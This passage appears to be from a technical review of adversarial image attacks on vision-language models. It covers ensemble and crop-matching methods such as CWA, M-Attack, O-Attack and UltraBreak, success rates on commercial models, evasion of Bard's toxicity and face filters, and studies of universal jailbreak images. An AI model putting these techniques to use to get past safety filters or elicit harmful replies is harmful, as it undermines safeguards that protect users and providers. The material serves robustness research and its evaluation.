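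Bard also had filters that blocked faces and violent or pornographic images. Some public toxicity detectors are small classifiers built on top of CLIP, so Dong and colleagues could attack Bard's toxicity filter with the objective they had already used. Of 100 toxic images, 36 got through. For the face filter, they used three public face detectors as surrogates. With a budget of 16, 4% and 8% of images got through on two sets of portraits, which gives little support to their remark that attackers can easily evade both filters. Doubling the budget raised those rates to 7% and 38%.

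### Why several surrogates work better than one

In a small trial on 20 photographs, Dong and colleagues varied the number of encoders used to make the adversarial images. With a single encoder, either none or one of the images fooled Bard (0% or 5%), depending on the encoder. Pairs of encoders fooled it with two or three images (10% to 15%), and all three together with four (20%). Using three encoders instead of two therefore added only one or two successes. The improvement over a single encoder is clearer, at three or four.

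The linear example with three inputs shows how this can happen. The old model had weights (0.5, −1, 2), which gave the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). If the attacker adds a second surrogate with weights (0.3, 1.4, 1.0) and raises the average score of the two, the gradient becomes the average of their weights, (0.4, 0.2, 1.5). All three components are positive, so the perturbation becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

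| Model | Weights | Effect of perturbation made on first surrogate | Effect of perturbation made on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | (0.5, −1, 2) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Second surrogate | (0.3, 1.4, 1.0) | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Unseen model | (0.4, 0.8, 1.5) | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The attack loses more than half its effect on the first surrogate, but its effect on the unseen model more than doubles, reaching the maximum the budget allows. Only the first surrogate had a negative weight on the second input, and the other surrogate's weight more than offset it.

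Adding the second surrogate would not have helped with every set of weights. If its middle weight had been 0.8 instead of 1.4, the average would have stayed slightly negative and the perturbation would not have changed, even though that weight would still have had the same sign as the unseen model's. If the unseen model had shared the first surrogate's negative weight, adding the second surrogate would have weakened the attack, because an ensemble helps only to the extent that its members share something with the target.

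Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, develop the same idea for real networks. An image optimised on too few surrogates does badly on new models, just as a network trained on too few examples memorises them and does badly on new ones. Adding surrogates helps, but each one takes more computation, so attackers rarely use more than a handful. Chen and colleagues therefore ask which properties of an image make it transfer when there are only a few surrogates.

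They write the loss so that a lower value means a more successful attack. Let pᵢ be the point nearest to the image x at which model i's loss reaches a local minimum. Close to that point, the loss is approximately

L(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves. They argue that the first term leaves little to gain, because the local minima of neural networks are nearly all about equally low. That leaves the second term. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated, its average over models is bounded by the average curvature multiplied by the average squared distance from x to the minima. In one dimension, an image at a distance of 1 from a model's minimum gives up 4 units of loss if the curvature is 8, but only half a unit if the curvature is 1.

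An image should transfer well if it lies in a flat region of the loss and close to the minima of all the surrogates. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness, and their Common Weakness Attack (CWA) searches for one. To find flat regions, CWA first moves the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack worse, then computes the improving step from there. An image in a narrow dip gains little from this procedure. To stay close to every minimum, CWA takes a small step on each surrogate in turn instead of one step on their average. This favours directions that the surrogates' gradients share.

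They tested the attack on 31 image classifiers. On one vision transformer, CWA's gradient-aligning part raised the success rate by nearly 30% compared with an older method that attacked the surrogates' average. They explain that only one surrogate resembled the target and the others outweighed it in a plain average, as in the linear example when the middle weight is 0.8.

The Bard study combined CWA with SSA, which varies the image's frequency spectrum during the search. Chen and colleagues had already tried the combination on Bard with far fewer search steps. Bard misdescribed 12% of the images at a budget of 16 and 28% at a budget of 32. With SSA alone, it misdescribed 20% at the larger budget.

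### M-Attack: matching random crops

Pushing an image away from its own embedding is easier than steering it to a chosen one, and in early 2025 targeted attacks still mostly failed on commercial models. That March, Li and colleagues examined the failures and introduced M-Attack. The failed perturbations looked like noise, spread almost evenly over the picture, with no recognisable detail from the target. The commercial models either still described the original picture or gave a changed description that did not match the target.

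Noise of this kind can score well on a surrogate because whole-image matching always presents the picture to the encoder in the same way. CLIP's vision transformers cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, and the search can tune every pixel to its place in that grid. A commercial model may resize the picture or divide it differently, and a pattern that depends on exact alignment may then fail.

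M-Attack changes what the encoders receive in each pass of the loop:

1. Cut a random crop from the current adversarial image and enlarge it to the encoder's input size.
2. Cut a random crop from the target picture in the same way.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two crops on every surrogate, and average the results.
4. Take a signed step and project, as in PGD.

In symbols, the objective for one pass is

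maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( Eⱼ(crop(x + δ)), Eⱼ(crop′(x\*)) )

with new crops drawn every time. Successive crops overlap, so the same part of the picture keeps reappearing at a different position and size. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment gains in one pass and loses in the next. What builds up is detail that raises the similarity in many crops, and a shape or texture from the target is more likely to do that than noise. The changes also stop being evenly spread. Pixels outside a crop receive no gradient in that pass, and random crops include the middle of a picture, where its subject usually is, more often than the edges.

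The attacker does not know which encoder the target uses or how the target prepares its pictures, so the attack averages over an ensemble of encoders and over different crops. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack needs the ensemble as well as the crops, since removing the ensemble lowered its performance by about 40%.

They also compared crop matching with matching whole pictures. The whole-picture images ended with the highest similarity on the surrogates, as expected, because the search had optimised exactly that quantity, but they transferred worst. The crop search optimises many partial views, so it gives up some whole-picture similarity. The lost similarity seems to be mostly the part that depends on one encoder and one alignment, which would not have transferred anyway. The linear example shows the same pattern, with the effect on the first surrogate falling from 0.35 to 0.15 as the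 effect on the unseen model rises. AttackVLM shows it too, since sentence matching scored higher on the surrogates and lower everywhere else.

Anyone who re-runs an attack on surrogates therefore cannot rely on the similarity score to check progress. A rising score shows that the search is working on the surrogates, but an attacker who picked the method with the better score would have picked the wrong one in both studies.

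*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the gradients from successive random crops are nearly at right angles to each other, so much of each step helps only with the crop that produced it.

### The results of 2025

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16. A language model scored the similarity of the captions in the usual way, but the score only had to exceed 0.3 for an attack to count as a success.

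| Target model | Success rate of M-Attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% |

The older methods did much worse on GPT-4o when Li and colleagues ran them for comparison. AttackVLM succeeded on 2% of the images, and SSA-CWA, the algorithm from the Bard study, on 9%. AnyAttack, which trains a network on a large collection of pictures to generate the perturbations, was the most successful of the other methods, at 42%.

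SSA-CWA succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4V in 2023, but only 9% of the time on GPT-4o in 2025. The models and the scoring differ, but the main reason for the drop is probably the change of goal. In 2023 any wrong main object counted as a success, while in 2025 the model had to describe one particular picture. Because the goal changed, the rise from 22% on Bard to 95% on GPT-4o doesn't measure how much attacks improved in those eighteen months. The 9% and 95% results on GPT-4o used the same goal and the same judge, so they are much better evidence that the algorithm made the difference.

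M-Attack's lead over AnyAttack was small on Claude 3.5, where it succeeded on 29% of the images and AnyAttack on 23%. With 100 images, that gap could easily be chance. The eight-point higher rate on Claude 3.7 could be too, so it doesn't show that the newer model was easier to fool. The gap between the Claude models and GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. M-Attack's surrogates were all CLIP encoders, so one possible explanation is that Claude's encoder resembles CLIP less than GPT-4o's does, but neither company has published enough about its encoder to settle this. Claude's low rates may therefore reflect the choice of surrogates as much as Claude's robustness, and tests with other encoders are relevant to that question.

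The threshold of 0.3 is also lenient. Under the scoring instructions that Shahgir and colleagues used for later attacks, two captions with the same subject should score at least 0.5, so an answer can pass at 0.3 without naming what the target picture shows. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 22.4% in a later test with a threshold of 0.8. The 95% is best read as the share of images that noticeably shifted GPT-4o's description towards the target, since far fewer made it describe the target picture closely.

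## One attack measured on successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models

Since Li and colleagues published M-Attack in March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models it was first tested on. Other researchers have run M-Attack on the newer models to compare it with their own attacks, so its success rates now cover commercial models released over about a year and a half.

M-Attack is useful for comparing successive models because it optimises its images using only public CLIP encoders, not the target model. The images are no better fitted to an old target than to a new one, so reusing old images and generating new ones with the same encoders should give similar success rates. If the rest of the test stays the same, any change in the rate between models should be due to the models. In practice, the scoring and the image set changed too.

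### M-Attack from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

The newer figures come from two groups. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack with six baselines, including M-Attack, which they ran in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao behind AttackVLM) ran M-Attack for their paper on its successor, M-Attack-V2. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and an October version added newer models.

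| Published | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Threshold | Judge | Image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o: 95%; GPT-4.5: 95% | 3.5: 29%; 3.7: 37% | 2.0: 78% | 0.3 | GPT-4o, presumably | 100 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5: 98% | 4.0: 8% | 2.5 Pro: 83% | 0.3 | GPT-4o | 100 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | Sonnet 4.6: 42.8% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 38.2% | 0.5 | Not named | 1,000 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 40% | Sonnet 5.5: 85% | 3.8 Flash: 88% | 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 |
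| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 28% | – | 3.8 Flash: 72% | 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,000 |

The judge in the first row is presumably GPT-4o, since Zhao and colleagues used it in February and describe their scoring as the same as M-Attack's. All the tests had a budget of 16, and the photographs to be altered came from one collection assembled by the organisers of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

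GPT models seem to have become harder to fool and Claude models easier. However, the September tests used a stricter threshold than the others, so their results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

The different thresholds do not explain the rise in success rates on Claude. M-Attack's 42.8% on Sonnet 4.6 was measured at a threshold above 0.3, and raising the threshold can only remove successes. Its rate at 0.3 would therefore be at least 42.8%, compared with 8% on Claude 4.0. Because that rate could be anywhere from 42.8% to 100%, it is unclear whether Sonnet 5.5 is easier to fool than Sonnet 4.6. The success rates of both M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 fell between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.0, then rose on later models. M-Attack-V2's rate was 67% on Claude 3.7, 30% on Claude 4.0 and 97% on Sonnet 5.5.

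The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret, since the stricter threshold would lower the rate even if the models were equally vulnerable. Nie and colleagues also report an average similarity score of 0.325 for GPT-5.4, which puts an upper limit on its rate at a threshold of 0.3. The 29.1% of images that scored above 0.5 contributed at least 0.291 × 0.5 = 0.146 to that average, leaving at most 0.179 for the others. At most 0.179 / 0.3 = 60% of all images could therefore have scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so M-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.3 must lie between 29% and 89%. The top of that range is nine points below the 98% on GPT-5, a gap that a different judge or different images could account for.

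The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is cleaner. Zhao and colleagues tested it with the same threshold and number of pairs as GPT-5, and M-Attack's rate fell from 98% to 40%. They changed the judge, but in tests by Shahgir and colleagues a change of judge moved one attack's average by only about ten points, compared with 58 here. Under the new judge, M-Attack also scored 95% on xAI's Grok 4.7 and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the judge isn't especially strict. The rate also fell under keyword matching, from 89% on GPT-5 to 51% on GPT-6 Astra at the loosest of three thresholds, and from 25% to 10% at the strictest.

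The Gemini results show no clear trend. The three rates measured on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.3 are 78%, 83% and 88%, and differences of that size could be due to chance. The 38.2% was measured at the stricter threshold on Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than 2.5 Pro. Nie and colleagues label Flash-Lite only as "Gemini 3.1", but they warn against treating one version's result as a measurement of others in the same family.

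The order of the models within each test is more reliable than the rates, because each test used the same judge and threshold for all its models. M-Attack did far better on GPT than on Claude in the first two tests, but did better on Claude in September and October. Both later papers show this reversal, although they used different thresholds.

### Why rates from different papers are hard to compare

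Repeated tests can give quite different results even within one paper. The October paper contains three figures for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, each with 100 pairs and apparently the same settings: 60%, 68% and 69%. The three figures for GPT-6 Luna are 76%, 58% and 72%. Some variation is expected, because the crops are random and the models could describe the same image differently each time. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% on Astra and 61% on Luna. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two papers that each used 100 pairs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The 58-point fall from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and the 77-point rise from Claude 4.0 to Sonnet 5.5 are much larger.

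The results for AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, differ by more than such variation can explain. It succeeded on 58% of images with the open model LLaVA-1.5 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but on 3.3% with LLaVA-1.6 in Nie and colleagues' tests. The threshold cannot be the whole reason, because AnyAttack's average similarity score on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.087, so at most 0.087 / 0.3 = 29% of its images could have scored above 0.3. The two versions of LLaVA differ, but the groups probably also ran AnyAttack differently. M-Attack's rates on the same two models were 95% and 73.9%, a gap that the thresholds could easily produce.

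Rerunning a published attack involves choices that a results table doesn't show. The published code for SSA-CWA, the attack from the Bard study, reads its files in alphabetical order, which puts image 10 before image 2. A tester who assumed numerical order would score the attack images against the wrong target pictures. Some of the pictures that SGHA-Attack uses were unreleased, so Zhao and colleagues used the fallback in the official code and measured success rates of 2% to 4% on GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The fallback may be largely responsible for these low rates.

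Both papers list an encoder called CLIP-G/14 among the surrogates for M-Attack-V2, but the files they identify are for different networks, ViT-g/14 in one paper and the larger ViT-bigG/14 in the other. Two runs of "M-Attack-V2" may therefore have optimised their images on different surrogates.

The best way to measure a revised algorithm's improvement is therefore to compare it with the original in the same paper, on the same targets.

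### M-Attack-V2: averaging over crops

Zhao and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between gradients from different crops. For two crops of the same image, it fell below 0.1 once their shared area was less than 80% of the total area they covered. For the crops used in successive passes of M-Attack, it was almost zero. The image hardly changes between passes, so nearly all of the difference in gradients must come from the cropping.

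The paper gives two reasons why overlapping crops produce inconsistent gradients. First, moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch in a vision transformer's grid. This alters how the patches interact throughout the network, and therefore the gradient at every pixel. ResNet-50, an older type of network without such a grid, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped heavily. Second, M-Attack also crops the target picture at random, so the search has a slightly different goal each time.

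M-Attack-V2 takes several crops in each pass and averages their gradients before changing the image. Whatever the gradients have in common remains, while the rest partly cancels. Zhao and colleagues give a bound on the variance that is left after averaging K crops:

variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single crop, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two crops, where an error is a deviation from the mean gradient. If the variance is 1, the correlation is 0.1 and there are ten crops, the upper bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With a hundred crops it is still 0.109, because extra crops can't remove an error that the crops share. The actual variance can be lower. If the crops are drawn independently from the same picture and the target stays fixed, the variance with ten crops is 0.1, as for any average of ten independent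 measurements.

A reduction like this makes a large difference when the useful part of the gradient is small. Suppose the part common to all crops has a squared length of 0.025 and the variance is 1. Two single-crop gradients would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.025 / 1.025, or 0.02. Averaging ten independent crops would cut the variance to 0.1, so two such averages would have a similarity of about 0.025 / 0.125, or 0.2. Zhao and colleagues measured similar values, almost zero for M-Attack and about 0.2 for M-Attack-V2.

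To keep the goal steadier, M-Attack-V2 replaces the severe crops of the target picture with mild changes and adds a few pictures of similar content as extra targets. If the attacker wants a model to see a bridge, these might be other photographs of bridges. For one encoder E, the search becomes

maximise (1/K) Σₖ [ sim( E(cropₖ(x + δ)), E(x\*) ) + (λ/P) Σₚ sim( E(cropₖ(x + δ)), E(xₚ) ) ]

where x\* is the main target, x₁ to x_P are the extra ones and λ sets their weight. M-Attack-V2 also remembers gradients from earlier passes. This helps with the corners of the picture, which random crops often miss. Finally, it uses four CLIP encoders, chosen to include different patch sizes, in place of M-Attack's three.

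| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |

These rates are for 100 pairs. On 1,000 pairs, replacing M-Attack with M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 28% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra, a larger gain than on 100 pairs, and from 26% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still resisted the revised attack better than the other 2026 models in the table, so its low rate with M-Attack was not due only to the older algorithm. A smaller budget weakened both attacks. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images across the three GPT-6 models, and M-Attack on at most 23%. With a budget of 4, neither exceeded 20%.

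Zhao and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that steadier gradients are the main reason for the improvement. M-Attack-V2 reached 67% on Claude 3.7, and still reached 62% without both the averaging over crops and the extra target pictures. Li and colleagues had reported 37% for M-Attack, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the new set of encoders or the way the search updates the image. M-Attack-V2 updates the image with Adam, which scales each pixel's step by the size of its recent gradients. Replacing Adam with ordinary signed steps lowered the rate on Claude 3.7 from 67% to 46%. The number of crops seems to matter more on newer GPT models. Increasing it from five to forty raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from just over 60% to about 70%.

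### O-Attack: rewarding agreement between encoders

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, so differences between the two must come from the algorithm. M-Attack compares only the final output of each encoder, while O-Attack compares several of the late layers, which Nie and colleagues chose after measuring how similarly different networks represent the same pictures.

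During the search, O-Attack also applies dropout, which switches off a small random share of each encoder's internal signals. Each pass therefore uses a slightly different version of the encoder, so a pattern that depends on one particular signal becomes unreliable. The maximum share that can be switched off increases during the search.

The objective rewards a high average score and penalises disagreement:

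maximise μᵥ − λᵥσᵥ² + α( μₜ − λₜσₜ² )

In the first part, μᵥ is the average similarity between the altered image and the target picture over all the encoders and crops, and σᵥ² is the variance of those similarities. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 on one encoder and 0.3 on another, while a second scores 0.6 on both. M-Attack would score them equally because both average 0.6. The variances are 0.09 and 0, so with λᵥ = 1, O-Attack scores the first at 0.51 and the second at 0.60. The higher score goes to the perturbation that works moderately well on both encoders, which is more likely to depend on something that a third encoder shares.

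The second part of the objective uses text, giving an image a better score when it is closer to captions of the target picture than to captions of the original. Removing the text from O-Attack lowered the average success rate on six commercial models from 81.4% to 64.2%. In AttackVLM and the Bard study, by contrast, adding text to the search made transfer worse. The results probably differ because AttackVLM's text version matched a sentence in place of a picture, whereas O-Attack uses captions alongside the picture. An image that fits the caption only through some quirk of one encoder would still score badly on the rest of O-Attack's objective.

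| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Seed 2.0 | 12.6% | 15.7% | 49.2% |

These tests, which used 1,000 pairs and the threshold of 0.5, show that measuring robustness with a single attack can be very misleading. GPT-5.4 was 30 points harder to fool than Sonnet 4.6 with M-Attack-V2, but the gap was only four points with O-Attack. Much of GPT-5.4's apparent resistance was therefore resistance to particular search methods, and an attacker could overcome it without access to the model and without new surrogates. Nie and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so we don't know whether the same is true of that model.

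The lowest rate among the ten commercial models was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. O-Attack averaged 81.7% on a separate group of fourteen widely used models. One of these, ByteDance's Seed 2.0, was the hardest of all 24 models for O-Attack. Its answers to some of the sample images may explain why. Other models simply described boats in a marina, but Seed 2.0 described a distorted, glitched image of boats, and it called another picture a surreal edit. A model that mentions the interference may get a lower similarity score even when it also describes the target. There are too few examples to tell how often this happened.

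O-Attack needs fewer surrogates than its predecessors. With a single encoder, it averaged 60.0% on the six commercial models, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack with three. It also did better at smaller budgets, scoring 47.7% at a budget of 8, compared with 33.2% for M-Attack-V2 and 12.2% for M-Attack. However, the search is slow, taking about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card, slightly less than M-Attack-V2.

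The images also misled the models when they answered questions instead of writing descriptions. Nie and colleagues asked the six models questions about the original photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the unaltered photographs to 29.3% on images made with M-Attack and 16.1% on those made with O-Attack. Causing an error is an easier goal, since any wrong answer counts, but the attacks did not use the questions when optimising the images. Nie and colleagues also found that such images can mislead models used for content moderation.

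### PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA

Two other algorithms from 2026 change which parts of the target picture the search tries to match. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* introduced PRAF-Attack in May. The attack starts with a blocky version of the target and restores the detail in stages, so the search matches the general layout before it can fit fine textures that only one encoder responds to.

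PRAF-Attack also uses intermediate layers, but it selects them by their gradients. For each layer, it calculates the change to the image that would bring that layer's output closer to the target's. It keeps the layer if this change points in a similar direction to the one that would bring the encoders' final outputs closer to the target's. Within the selected layers, it compares the two images patch by patch and ignores the patches that match worst. For example, if one photograph has a bird in the middle and the other has empty sky there, forcing those patches to match would waste part of the allowed perturbation.

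PRAF-Attack transferred better than seven earlier attacks, including M-Attack-V2, in tests on six open models and six commercial ones, including Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7. Part of its lead may come from its five surrogates, which included a small vision-language model and DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, while the earlier attacks kept the settings from their original papers.

IAU-FOA deals with mismatched patches in another way. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed it from FOA-Attack, their 2025 feature-alignment method, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. FOA-Attack groups the patches of each picture into clusters and pairs the clusters using optimal transport, a method for moving one set of quantities onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each cluster carries an equal share of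 the total, and the penalty for moving a share between two clusters is higher the less alike they are. This brought a modest improvement over M-Attack, with an average of 44.0% against 36.2% on Nie and colleagues' ten commercial models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack did better than M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra (36% against 28%) but worse on GPT-6 Luna (24% against 32%).

FOA-Attack has to pair every cluster with something, even if the cluster has no sensible counterpart. IAU-FOA lets a cluster go partly unmatched, with a penalty proportional to how well its best match fits. A cluster whose best match is half as good as the average incurs half the usual penalty, so it has less influence on the search. IAU-FOA also darkens, brightens and tints copies of the image in every pass, which favours perturbations that survive differences in how commercial systems process images.

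Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and then on five more recent ones. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, optimal transport limits the share of the total assigned to wrong pairs. If the transport cost of each correct pair is at least Δ lower than that of any wrong alternative, this share is at most ε·ln(K)/Δ, where K is the number of clusters and ε is a smoothing constant, not the perturbation budget. With ten clusters, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is 46%, compared with 90% if every cluster were matched equally with every other. With Δ = 0.2, the formula gives more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proof also applies to the strict pairing of FOA-Attack, not to the relaxed version that distinguishes IAU-FOA, so only the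 experiments support the relaxation.

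## Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer among more than forty open models

M-Attack and its successors make commercial models misdescribe pictures, using images optimised only on public encoders. Jailbreak images transferred poorly when Schaeffer and colleagues tested them in 2024 on more than 40 open vision-language models. Images that jailbroke the attacked models had almost no effect on the rest. The researchers had reasons to expect transfer, since images that fool one classifier often fool others, and a text jailbreak optimised on open language models had worked on closed ones. The study appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

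### One image for many requests

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of adapter-based models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 more by pairing each of six language models with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2). They could therefore compare models that shared either the encoder or the language model, but not both.

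Each attack searched for a single universal image. Given requests q₁ to q_N, each with a harmful reply r₁ to r_N, and a set of attacked models m, the search minimised

L(x) = − Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ( rₙ | qₙ, x )

where pₘ is the probability that model m gives to the whole reply. This is the same loss that Carlini's and Qi's groups used, but summed over several models as well as over requests. There was no small perturbation budget, so every pixel could take any value. The search started from random noise or an ordinary photograph.

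The researchers used three sets of paired requests and replies. Two sets each had 416 pairs for optimising the images and 104 for testing them. The third covered 51 harmful topics, with 48,000 pairs for optimising and 12,000 for testing. An image counted as universal only if it worked on the test requests, which were not used to optimise it.

To count as a success, a reply had to be both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, which ruled out nonsense. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5, and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% therefore means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of the attempts succeeded. The team also tried two ready-made safety classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and one from HarmBench, but left out the results because their labels often differed from the researchers' own judgement.

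### Success on the attacked models only

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images did not transfer to the other models, even when the attacked model and the new one shared an encoder or a language model. The result was the same whichever set of requests the optimisation used, and whether it started from noise or a photograph.

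Optimising an image on an ensemble of models did not make it transfer either. Three images, each optimised on a different group of eight models, jailbroke every model in their own group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search has too many possible images to choose from. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so there are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. The text jailbreak they compared it with had 20 tokens, which allows only about 10¹⁰⁰ texts. The image search can therefore succeed on eight models without finding anything they have in common. For example, suppose one model's score depends only on the first input and another's only on the second. A perturbation that raises both inputs succeeds on both models but has no effect on a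 third model whose score depends only on the third input.

The large number of possible images may help an attacker with white-box access, as Qi and colleagues argued. It may also hinder transfer, although Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this idea.

### Retrained versions of the same model

The team then looked for transfer where it seemed most likely, between models that began with the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and the same random weights in the connecting network. The models differed in only one detail of their later training.

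Extra training data weakened the jailbreak but did not eliminate it. The team optimised an image on a model trained with LLaVA-1.5's data, then tested it on three models trained on the same data plus one or two more datasets. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model used to optimise it.

The attack also became less effective as the model trained longer on the same data. This time the team attacked a model after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and tested the image on copies of the same model saved after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. After three epochs the score was about 40%, only ten points above the score without an attack.

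An image optimised on a model trained in one stage did not transfer at all to a version trained in two. In one-stage training, the connecting network and the language model learn together from the start, while in two-stage training the connecting network learns alone first and then both learn together. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that the extra stage in effect starts the connecting network from different weights, so the way visual information enters the language model must be critical for transfer. Experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) support this, since jailbreaks optimised on the connecting network's output did transfer.

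A stored jailbreak image may therefore keep some of its effect after a light update, but lose nearly all of it after more training or a change in how the model's parts are joined. The updated model is not necessarily safer, because re-running the attack worked on every model the team tried it on.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used nine of these closely related models to improve transfer to a chosen target. They set one model aside as the target, optimised an image on one, two or all eight of the others, and tested it on the target. Transfer improved as they attacked more models. With eight, the score was close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, to which no image transferred.

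The earlier ensembles had also contained eight models, so similarity to the target mattered more than the size of the ensemble. But few attackers could obtain models that similar. When the target was the two-epoch checkpoint, for example, the ensemble included checkpoints from before and after it. An attacker might find similar enough models if the target is a public model that a company has fine-tuned, but not if it is a closed model like GPT-5. The team also had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker can't use the result to determine in advance which surrogates are close enough.

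### How far the negative result reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a transferable jailbreak image doesn't prove that none exists, and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. For instance, their search did not use random crops, which had made a large difference to attacks on image descriptions.

The models were also fairly small, with language models of at most about 13 billion parameters, and most came from the same collection. Their similarity makes the lack of transfer more surprising, because attacks should transfer more easily between models built in similar ways. Because the sample was so limited, the study cannot establish what would happen with large commercial models.

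Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that jailbreak images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this. Niu's group counted any reply that did not begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. Schaeffer's group also gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples without any image, and its reply was almost the same as the published one.

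### UltraBreak

Cui, Li and colleagues reported stronger evidence of transfer in February 2026, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, UltraBreak, optimises one universal image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. They attribute earlier failures to overfitting. In their account, the usual loss rewards only one exact sequence of tokens, and the search finds fragile pixel patterns that produce this sequence on the surrogate but not on other models. Using only one surrogate can't fully explain those failures, since images optimised on Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles of eight models had also failed to transfer.

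UltraBreak changes both the image and the loss. At each step it randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, so a pattern has to work in many positions. It also limits extreme pixel values and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. The resulting images contain smooth patterns that resemble text. Cui and colleagues think these transfer better because many vision-language models learn to read text and recognise shapes.

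The new loss rewards replies with the right meaning even if the wording differs. For a target reply of T tokens, it is

L = (1/T) Σₜ [ 1 − cos( μₜ, eₜ ) ]

where μₜ is the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the surrogate gives them. The other vector, eₜ, is a weighted average of the embeddings of the current and later tokens in the target reply.

Suppose the target is the single word "sure", with the embedding (1, 0), while "certainly" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "sorry" has (0, 1). With one image, the model gives "sure" a probability of 0.1 and "certainly" 0.9. With another, it gives "sure" 0.1 and "sorry" 0.9. The usual loss is 2.30 for both images, because it depends only on the probability of "sure". The new loss is 0.16 for the first image and 0.89 for the second, so the search can favour the first, which is much closer to success.

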